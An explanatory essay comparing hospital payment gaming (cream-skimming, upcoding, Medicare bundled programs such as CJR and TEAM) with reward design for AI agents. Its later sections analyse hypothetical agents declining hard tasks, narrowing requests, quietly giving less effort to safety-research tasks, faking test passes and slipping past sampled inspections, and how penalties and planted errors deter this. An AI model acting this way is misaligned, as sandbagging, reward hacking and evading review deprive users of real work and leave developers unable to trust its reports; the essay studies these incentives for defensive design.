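| Average per episode | Hospitals that stayed | Hospitals that left |
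|---|---|---|
| Total bills before CJR | $26,146 | $27,776 |
| Change in total bills while CJR was compulsory | −$791 | −$665 |
| Change in bills from institutions after discharge | −$518 | −$176 |

The hospitals that stayed started with bills about $1,600 lower than those that left. They also reduced their total bills more while the program was compulsory, but that difference was small enough to be chance. The difference in reductions was clearer for bills from nursing and rehabilitation facilities, but it shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for each hospital's earlier trend. There is therefore stronger evidence that hospitals stayed because they could gain without changing than because they had responded well.

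The hospitals that stayed also had better quality scores. Einav and colleagues estimate that the voluntary version of CJR was modestly better for society than fee-for-service, despite the unearned bonuses.

Another voluntary program, Bundled Payments for Care Improvement, produced a different pattern. Hospitals could join from late 2013, and by the end of 2016, about 300 of some 2,530 eligible hospitals had joined for joint replacements. Comparing members with non-members could mislead, because the hospitals that could cut spending the most may have been the most likely to join. In *Selection and Causal Effects in Voluntary Programs*, Gupta, Martinez and Navathe (2023) instead used the payment formula, which offered more to hospitals with high past spending and many operations. They compared hospitals that stood to gain a lot with hospitals that did not, and used the difference in how many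 joined to estimate the program's effect.

This method gave an estimated 11 percent reduction in spending among hospitals that joined because of the money, while a simple comparison of members and non-members over time gave only 3 percent. The simple comparison understated the effect because, without the program, members' spending would have fallen more slowly than other hospitals'. The researchers found no sign that hospitals with more to gain from changing their care were more likely to join.

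Gupta and colleagues attribute the contrast with CJR to when hospitals chose. Hospitals joining the earlier program had to guess how well they could manage a patient's whole recovery, a task they had little experience with. CJR hospitals chose after two years of results. The finding is also limited because fewer than one hospital in five joined under the formula, and a test based on so few hospitals could miss moderate differences.

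The current version of the working paper, *Inducing Participation and Performance Using Financial Incentives*, no longer mentions the lack of sorting in its abstract. It reports that hospitals drawn in by the financial incentives had larger savings than the average participant, and that the quality of their care worsened in some respects. Changes in patient mix did not explain the savings.

Volunteers do not always save more than hospitals required to take part. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Study Finds No Spending Difference Between Voluntary, Mandated Bundled Payment Programs* (2021) describes one such result, from a team led by Joshua Liao of the University of Washington. These studies give little reason to expect a voluntary program to attract mainly the providers who can improve the most.

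### How an AI agent could avoid hard tasks

Developers usually assign an AI agent's training tasks, so the agent can select easy work only if it has some other way to do so. For example, the developer might let it decline tasks, renegotiate them or choose among them. The arguments below are based on how such rewards work, not on experiments with agents.

An agent with ten tasks might have a 90 percent chance of completing each of the six easy ones and a 30 percent chance of completing each of the four hard ones. If it attempted all ten, it would complete 6.6 on average.

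| Agent's choice | Tasks completed | Score per task attempted | Score per task assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt all ten | 6.6 | 66% | 66% |
| Decline the four hard tasks | 5.4 | 90% | 54% |

An agent scored only on the tasks it attempts has an incentive to decline hard ones, just as a surgeon judged by the death rate of their operations has an incentive to refuse sick patients. Counting every assigned task removes this incentive. Dranove and colleagues wanted to count every patient with an illness for the same reason.

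But if declining earns nothing, the agent has no reason to admit that it cannot do a task. Suppose the developer gives 1 point for success, 0 for failure and 0.4 for an honest refusal. The agent does best to decline any task with less than a 40 percent chance of success, including all four hard ones. The right reward for refusing depends on the damage a failed attempt would do. A 40 percent threshold is sensible if the agent might delete a customer database, but if failure would only waste a few minutes of computing, the user would probably prefer that it try. Similarly, a surgeon who refuses a patient unlikely to survive an operation may be making the right medical decision.

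An agent that can talk to its user can make its job easier more subtly, by asking to narrow the request. If the user wants every date error in the online shop fixed, the agent might ask whether it can fix only those involving February 29. Such questions are sometimes useful, but if the developer scores the agent against the request it finally agrees on with the user, training will favor questions that make the job easier. Scoring the result against the original request would reduce this incentive, but the agent would then lose points when the user really did want less.

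Agents that choose jobs from a shared queue are the closest parallel to hospitals choosing patients. Suppose each completed job earns 1 point. A short job takes 10 steps and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while a long one takes 100 steps and succeeds 60 percent of the time. The short job earns an average of 0.09 points per step and the long one 0.006, so an agent with a limited number of steps will leave the long jobs in the queue. The developer would have to award 15 points for completing a long job to make the two equally attractive.

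Giving agents more points for harder jobs is risk adjustment, and it has the same weakness as in health care. If the developer assigns points by the length of the job description, agents can pick easy jobs with long descriptions. Some sorting helps users, though. They benefit when a stronger agent takes the hard jobs and a cheaper one takes the rest, just as patients benefit when difficult operations go to the hospitals best able to do them.

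An agent can also cream-skim within a single assignment by doing the easy parts and skipping the rest. Agents do sometimes skip parts of an assignment, as in the tests where they left required files unread. But those tests do not show that the agents chose the easiest files to read, so they are better evidence of incomplete work than of cream-skimming.

### Training only on solvable tasks

Developers can also select the easier tasks themselves. A task provides no training signal under GRPO when every attempt at it fails, so removing such tasks from the training set saves compute. But a task that looks impossible after a few attempts may only be hard. Pu and colleagues kept the hardest tasks and sampled 32 attempts at each, which made rare successes more likely to appear.

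Developers filter tasks this way to avoid wasting computing, and the agent never sees the tasks they remove, so the filtering does not mean that the agent prefers easy work. The filtering can still leave the agent with little practice at hard problems. If the developer also filters the test set, the reported success rate will overstate how well the agent handles users' tasks, much as a surgeon's results look better when the sickest patients are left out.

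Developers are also likely to leave out tasks that lack a reliable automatic check, whether or not the tasks are difficult. DeepSeek limited reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing for this reason. To learn what filtering has removed, a developer can keep a random sample of the unfiltered tasks and test the finished agent on it.

### Uneven effort on accepted tasks

An agent may accept every task but put less effort into some kinds of work. Suppose a model completes 30 percent of coding tasks described as product work but only 20 percent of those described as safety research, and reports the same effort on both.

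This would resemble a hospital that favors some patients over others, but it would not prove cream-skimming, because the safety tasks might be harder. The model also accepted the tasks instead of declining them, so any reduced effort would be closer to skimping. Even that comparison is loose, because a hospital skimps on expensive patients to save money, and the model may have nothing similar to save.

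To look for the cause, the developer could give the model identical tasks under both descriptions, with the same reward. If the gap remained, neither difficulty nor reward could explain it. The cause might instead be learned objections to particular research. If the gap disappeared, the developer could train the model with a higher reward for hard tasks. If the model then shifted its effort toward them, that would suggest it had been favoring easy work.

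Uneven effort is harder to notice than refusal. A developer can count the tasks that an agent declines and give them to another agent or a person. But if an agent accepts a task and quietly does it badly, the developer may conclude that the task was too hard or that the research idea behind it was wrong.

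## Combining a coarse reward with finer checks

A rule that stops one kind of gaming usually leaves another open, so payers combine several rules. Ellis and McGuire's mixed payment, a case price plus a partial fee, reduces both overprovision and skimping, but hospitals can still exaggerate diagnoses or avoid expensive patients. Medicare pays mainly a fixed price for each hospital stay and adds corrections to it. Developers can build an AI agent's reward similarly, although penalties can work very differently in training than in health care.

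### Extra payment for extreme cases

Medicare's outlier payments give a hospital less reason to avoid or skimp on the rare patient whose care costs several times the normal payment for the stay. In fiscal 2027, a stay qualifies once its costs exceed that payment by $49,346, according to HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026). That threshold is almost $9,000 higher than the year before, but Medicare still pays 80 percent of costs above it, or 90 percent for burns.

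Suppose the normal payment is $20,000 and the patient's care costs $120,000. Medicare adds 80 percent of the costs above $69,346, or about $40,500, so the hospital loses about $59,500 instead of $100,000. Above that threshold, another $1,000 of care costs the hospital only $200, so it has less reason to skimp on this patient but also less reason to avoid waste.

Medicare pays for this insurance by lowering the base rate for every stay by 5.1 percent. It estimates the cost of a stay by multiplying the hospital's charges by its past ratio of costs to charges. This gives hospitals a new way to game the payment. If the ratio is 0.25, the $120,000 patient has charges of $480,000. A hospital that raises its list prices by 20 percent appears to have spent $144,000 on the same care, and its outlier payment rises by $19,200 until Medicare updates the ratio. Medicare can recover some of this money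 later by recalculating the payment.

### TEAM: one price with several corrections

In January 2026 Medicare began the Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM), a five-year program that combines most of these tools. It covers five kinds of surgery: heart bypass, joint replacement, hip and thigh fracture repair, spinal fusion and major bowel operations. According to *Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment and the Future of Hospital Reimbursement* (2024), the program includes 188 metropolitan areas, which together have a quarter of Medicare's beneficiaries.

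Under the payment rules in CMS's *Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM) Model Overview* (2025), an episode runs from the surgery through the 30th day after discharge. As in CJR, Medicare settles with the hospital afterward against a target price. TEAM bases that price on three years of bills in the hospital's region. Before settling, Medicare lowers the target by 1.5 or 2 percent as its share of the expected savings.

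If joint replacements in a region cost $25,000 on average, the target is $24,500. A hospital whose bills average $23,500 earns $1,000 per episode. A hospital whose bills average $24,800 owes $300 per episode, even though its average is below the region's.

| Part of TEAM | Gaming it discourages | Gaming it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One target price per episode | Unnecessary care within 30 days | Skimping, or moving care past day 30 |
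| Higher targets for patients with more recorded risk | Avoiding older and sicker patients | Upcoding |
| Ignoring the part of a bill above the 99th percentile | Avoiding patients who might have extreme costs | Waste above that level |
| Quality score | Skimping that affects the score | Skimping that saves more than the score costs |
| Check on spending in the 30 days after the episode | Postponing a lot of care | Postponing a little |
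| Compulsory participation | Joining only when it pays | Choosing among patients |

The quality score covers readmissions, complications and, for joint replacements, patients' reports of how they are doing. For most hospitals, it can change the bonus or repayment by up to 10 percent. Suppose a hospital that earns a bonus of $1,000 per episode saves another $200 by dropping a home visit, and its quality score falls from the best possible to the worst. If that reduces its bonus by the full 10 percent, it keeps $1,080, so it still gains $80 by dropping the visit. The quality score is therefore a weak defense against skimping, unless the skimping also leads to expensive care within 30 days.

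The check on later spending is also lenient. Medicare deducts money only if a hospital's average spending in those 30 days is more than three standard deviations above the regional average. If the regional average is $2,000 and the standard deviation is $400, a hospital at the average can postpone $1,000 of care per patient from day 28 to day 32 without a deduction. A longer episode would make postponing care harder. CMS exempted TEAM hospitals from CJR-X partly so that it can compare TEAM's 30-day episodes with CJR-X's 90-day episodes.

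TEAM also limits what hospitals as a group can gain by recording more illness. A correction, capped at 5 percent, keeps risk adjustment from raising the average target price. But if recorded risk rises by 4 percent across the region, the $24,500 target of a hospital whose records have not changed falls by about $940. Like Medicare's other across-the-board cuts for coding, the correction protects the budget but penalizes hospitals that don't record more illness.

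TEAM requires hospitals in selected areas to accept all five kinds of episode. This rule responds to the failure of an earlier program, Bundled Payments for Care Improvement Advanced, which let hospitals choose whether to join and for which episodes. Participating hospitals reduced spending between 2018 and 2021, but Medicare paid them so much in bonuses that it lost $171 million, according to Health Capital's *Study Questions Sustainability of Voluntary Bundled Payments*. CMS now intends to propose letting some doctor-owned hospitals join TEAM voluntarily, and HFMA reports concerns that this would again let hospitals participate selectively and choose profitable patients.

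### What TEAM may save

It is too early to measure TEAM's effect, but Zhou, Buxbaum and Ryan (2026), in *Simulating the Impact of the Transforming Episode Accountability Model*, projected its finances for 710 hospitals. They trained a statistical model on 2021 data from the voluntary program and assumed that TEAM would reduce spending by $500 per episode. Under that assumption, Medicare would save $2.6 million in 2026 and $46.6 million in 2030. The 2026 figure is probably low partly because every hospital can choose a version of TEAM that year with bonuses and no repayments.

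The simulation estimates how much of a given spending reduction Medicare might keep. Even five years at the 2030 level would save $233 million, well below CMS's estimate of $368 million for the whole program. Because the $500 is an assumption, the simulation cannot show whether hospitals will cut spending or whether patients will do worse.

The simulation also projects that in 2030 the average payment per episode would be $962 for safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor patients, but $77 for urban hospitals outside that group. HFMA's *TEAM could cost most participating hospitals millions, analysis finds* describes a separate analysis that is much less favorable to hospitals. Whether a hospital gains depends heavily on its target price as well as on how it changes its care.

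### How large a penalty must be

None of these corrections stops a hospital from inventing a diagnosis. For that, a payer needs audits and a penalty. Suppose a false claim brings in *G*, an audit catches it with probability *d*, and a hospital that is caught repays *G* and also pays a penalty *F*. On average, the false claim earns

(1 − *d*) × *G* − *d* × *F*

so it is unprofitable when

*F* > *G* × (1 − *d*) ÷ *d*

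In the hip-replacement example, reporting a false major complication moved the stay from DRG 470 to DRG 469 and earned the hospital an extra $7,457. If audits catch 5 percent of such claims, the penalty on top of repayment must exceed 19 times that amount, or about $142,000, to make them unprofitable on average. If audits catch half, the penalty must exceed $7,457. If the payer only takes its money back, the false claim is profitable on average at any detection rate below 100 percent.

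A large penalty also threatens hospitals that make honest mistakes or treat patients whose diagnoses are debatable. These hospitals may respond by leaving real illnesses off their claims, as some may have done after the upcoding lawsuits of the 1990s.

### Searching for better rules in a simulated hospital

Testing such combinations in real hospitals takes years, so researchers also test them in simulations. In Wang and colleagues' simulated hospital, the audits that pushed teams toward easier patients also cut upcoding, from 63.6 to 0.1 percent when teams cared equally about profit and health. Larger bonuses for measured performance made the scores a worse guide to patients' health. When the hospital could reassign more of its fixed total capacity, waiting times rose if it favored the teams with the best scores, but not if it gave each team a fixed share of the reassigned capacity.

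The researchers then used a language model to search for better rules. The rules were short programs that controlled settings such as bonuses, capacity and the weight each team gave to profit. The model started from nine handwritten programs and edited them over 200 rounds. The main search scored programs on the hospital's funds and reputation, with deductions for upcoding, rejected patients and unsafe delays.

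| Program | Upcoding | Patients rejected | Final funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, seeking profit | 75.8% | 6.8% | 7,288 |
| Found by searching for profit alone | 80.7% | 6.8% | 7,354 |
| Best handwritten program for the mixed goal | 0% | 5.8% | 5,446 |
| Found by searching for the mixed goal | 0% | 3.3% | 5,481 |

Wang and colleagues emphasize that the last program eliminated the upcoding seen under the profit-seeking one. But the best handwritten program for the same goal had already done so. The search could also edit the formula the simulated billing staff used to choose a diagnosis. The winning program subtracts 100 points from any diagnosis that exaggerates the patient's condition by more than a set amount, so the staff never choose one. A payer can't rewrite the motives of a hospital's billing staff this way. The drop in rejections from 5.8 to 3.3 percent, without lower funds,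 is better evidence for the search.

A simulation like this can show that a rule fails even against simple, predictable responses, but not that a rule is safe, because real hospitals may respond in ways other than the five available to the simulated teams. Upcoding got worse when the search optimized for profit alone, so an automated search for reward rules can score well on a poorly chosen goal while making behavior worse.

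### Step rewards that cancel out

A developer who wants to guide an agent's steps without changing what it ultimately pursues can use potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The developer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that estimates how promising the agent's situation is. Each step earns an added reward of

*β* × Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

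where *β* is the discount, the factor by which training reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, apply the method to agents whose situation includes everything they have read and done.

In the checkout repair, let the potential be the estimated chance of passing the tests, and let *β* be 1.

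| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the tests | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2. Find the date function | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 3. Rewrite an unrelated settings file | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4. Correct the leap-year rule | 0.75 | 0.95 | +0.20 |
| 5. Rerun the tests and submit | 0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |

The added rewards sum to −0.50. Written out, the sum is

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) + (Φ₄ − Φ₃) + (Φ₅ − Φ₄) = Φ₅ − Φ₀

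When the added rewards are summed over an attempt, every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels out. The developer fixes the last potential at zero, and every attempt starts from the same potential of 0.50. The added rewards therefore total −0.50 for every attempt, whatever the agent does in between, and the ranking of attempts by final result does not change. The same cancellation works with a discount below 1, as long as the added reward uses the same discount as the rest of the training.

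This prevents the kind of overprovision seen in the video editor. An agent that raises the potential, undoes its work and raises it again gains nothing overall. The final potential must be zero, or an agent could gain reward by submitting work that only looks promising.

Basic GRPO gains nothing from shaping, because shaping adds the same amount to every attempt's score and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's mean. To benefit from shaping, the developer needs a training method that credits each step according to the rewards that follow it. Shaping also preserves the flaws of the outcome reward, such as the credit for an edited test.

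### When step rewards keep the best action best

Many step rewards do not have this form, and some are still harmless. Wu and colleagues prove exactly when. At each point in a task, take the actions that lead to the highest total of future step rewards, and the actions that lead to the best expected final result. Following the step rewards always gives the best result if and only if

best actions by step rewards ⊆ best actions by final result

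at every point, where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The numbers need not match, but a tie can break the condition if a worse action shares first place.

The condition also indicates how accurate the estimates must be. Suppose the best action leads to success 60 percent of the time and the next best 50 percent. If every estimate is off by less than 5 points, half the gap, the best action still has the highest estimate. If the first estimate is 6 points too low and the second 6 points too high, they become 54 and 56 percent, and the agent learns the wrong action.

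Wu and colleagues tested the condition on a task in which an agent is penalized for using tools that give clues about a hidden answer. An agent trained on outcomes came close to the best possible plan. An agent rewarded only for the immediate progress from each clue undervalued tools that help mainly by making later clues more useful. The researchers then gave each step more credit for later progress. Once that credit carried over at 95 percent per step, the condition held at every point they tested, and the agent again behaved nearly optimally.

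A small pretrained language model also became shortsighted under the immediate reward. But the tasks were artificial, and the researchers wrote the step rewards by hand. In a real coding task, nobody can list the best actions at every point, so a developer can check the condition only on small examples.

### Hidden tests and planted errors

A developer can keep some tests hidden and run them on every attempt, so that an agent cannot pass by writing code just for the visible ones. A person or another model can also inspect a random sample of trajectories for cheating that the tests miss. The inspector's own incentives then matter, because if one trajectory in 1,000 contains a false pass, an AI inspector rewarded for accuracy can be right 99.9 percent of the time by approving everything.

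Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyze this problem for people who are paid to check an AI system's answers. In their simplest example, effort *e* is a number between 0 and 1, it catches an error with probability *e*, and it costs the worker *e*²/2. If the AI system is wrong with probability *p* and the worker earns *R* for each correct answer, the worker chooses

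*e* = *p* × *R*

To get an effort of 0.5, the employer must pay 5 per answer when the system is wrong 10 percent of the time, and 500 when it is wrong 0.1 percent of the time. More elaborate payments based only on accuracy also grow without limit as errors become rarer.

The paper's remedy is to plant known errors in a fraction *ρ* of the tasks and pay a bonus *b* for each one the worker corrects. The worker's effort is then at least *ρ* × *b*, however accurate the AI system is. With errors in 5 percent of tasks and a bonus of 10, the worker again chooses an effort of 0.5, and the bonuses average only 0.25 per task.

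A developer could train an AI inspector the same way, by adding known false passes to the trajectories it reviews. This works only if the inspector can't tell planted errors from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that people have already corrected, which look natural but are limited in number.

### A combined reward for a coding agent

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent for 100 updates and scores each attempt as

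*P* + *w* × (average step score) − 0.002 × (number of steps) − *F* × *C*

*P* is 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 if it fails. A process reward model gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The weight *w* on these scores is 0.1 for the first 20 updates and then falls steadily to zero by the 40th, because a fading step reward worked better than a fixed one for the video editor. The weight is too small for step scores to outweigh a pass, and because the scores are averaged, the agent can't increase its reward just by taking more steps.

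The charge of 0.002 per step covers computing. A person inspects a random 5 percent of the passing attempts. If the inspector finds that the agent cheated, *P* becomes 0 and *C* becomes 1, so the agent also loses the penalty *F*. Assume that inspectors recognize 80 percent of the false passes they examine, which makes the detection rate 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 percent.

Assume that an honest attempt takes 40 steps and passes with probability *h*, while cheating takes 10 steps. Cheating saves 0.06 in computing charges. After the step reward has faded, cheating is unprofitable when

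*F* > (1 − *d* − *h* + 0.06) ÷ *d*

| Chance that an honest attempt passes | Penalty needed at 4% detection | At 20% detection | At 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.5 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 18.0 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 10.5 | 1.3 | None |
| 90% | 3.0 | None | None |

The penalty has to be largest on tasks the agent cannot solve, because an honest attempt at them earns no reward. A developer who does not know which tasks those are would have to set the penalty at 25.5 for every task.

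### What the penalty calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that training responds to average rewards, as a hospital might respond to expected profit. Standard GRPO does not, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at an impossible task. Four fail honestly and score 0, and four cheat and score 1. Ignoring the computing charge, a penalty of 24 should make cheating break even.

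At 4 percent detection, the inspector catches none of the four false passes in about 85 percent of such groups, so each gets an advantage of +1. When the inspector catches one, that attempt gets about −2.6 and the other three get +0.45 each. A larger penalty hardly helps, because no advantage can fall below −2.65 in a group of eight. On average, a false pass still gets about +0.8, compared with +1 without inspection, so the agent would learn to cheat even though the penalty looks sufficient in theory.

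Without the division, the average advantage of a false pass in this example is zero at a penalty of 24, as the formula predicts. But the training signal would depend on rare, very large penalties, which can make learning unstable. The developer could instead inspect every attempt at a sampled task. With standard GRPO and a perfect inspector, false passes would get an advantage of −1 on inspected tasks and +1 on the others, so the developer would have to inspect half of all tasks to bring the average to zero. Hidden tests are more practical at that scale because they can run on every attempt.

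The detection rate may also fall during training, because the agent learns from the false passes that go undetected and may come to favor the kinds that inspectors miss. If inspectors recognize only 20 percent of the false passes they examine, the detection rate drops to 1 percent and the penalty needed on an impossible task rises from 25.5 to 105.

Inspectors can also punish honest work. In METR's study of AI-written code, maintainers approved 68 percent of human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. If an equally strict inspector treated every rejected change as a false pass, 1.6 percent of honest passes would be penalized. A penalty of 25.5 would then lower the average value of an honest pass from 1 to less than 0.6. The developer should therefore reserve the large penalty for clear cheating, such as an edited test, and use a smaller deduction for poor quality.

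### The gaming that remains

Even with perfect inspections, the agent could give up too early. Suppose it has a 15 percent chance of solving a hard task by taking another 100 steps. Those steps would reduce its reward by 0.2 and earn an average of 0.15, so the reward favors stopping, although the user might gladly pay for the attempt. If the developer penalizes steps only in attempts that pass, the agent no longer gains by giving up, but it also has no reason to abandon a hopeless task.

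The agent can also neglect anything that neither the tests nor the inspectors check, such as whether the next programmer can understand the code. The computing charge makes this worse, as it did for the security check in the checkout repair. Inspectors could start checking whether the code is clear, but they inspect only 5 percent of passes, so a small deduction for confusing code would have little effect.

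Penalties after the fact also don't help when a single mistake is too harmful to allow. If the agent can delete a customer database, the developer needs to block the command or require approval before it runs.
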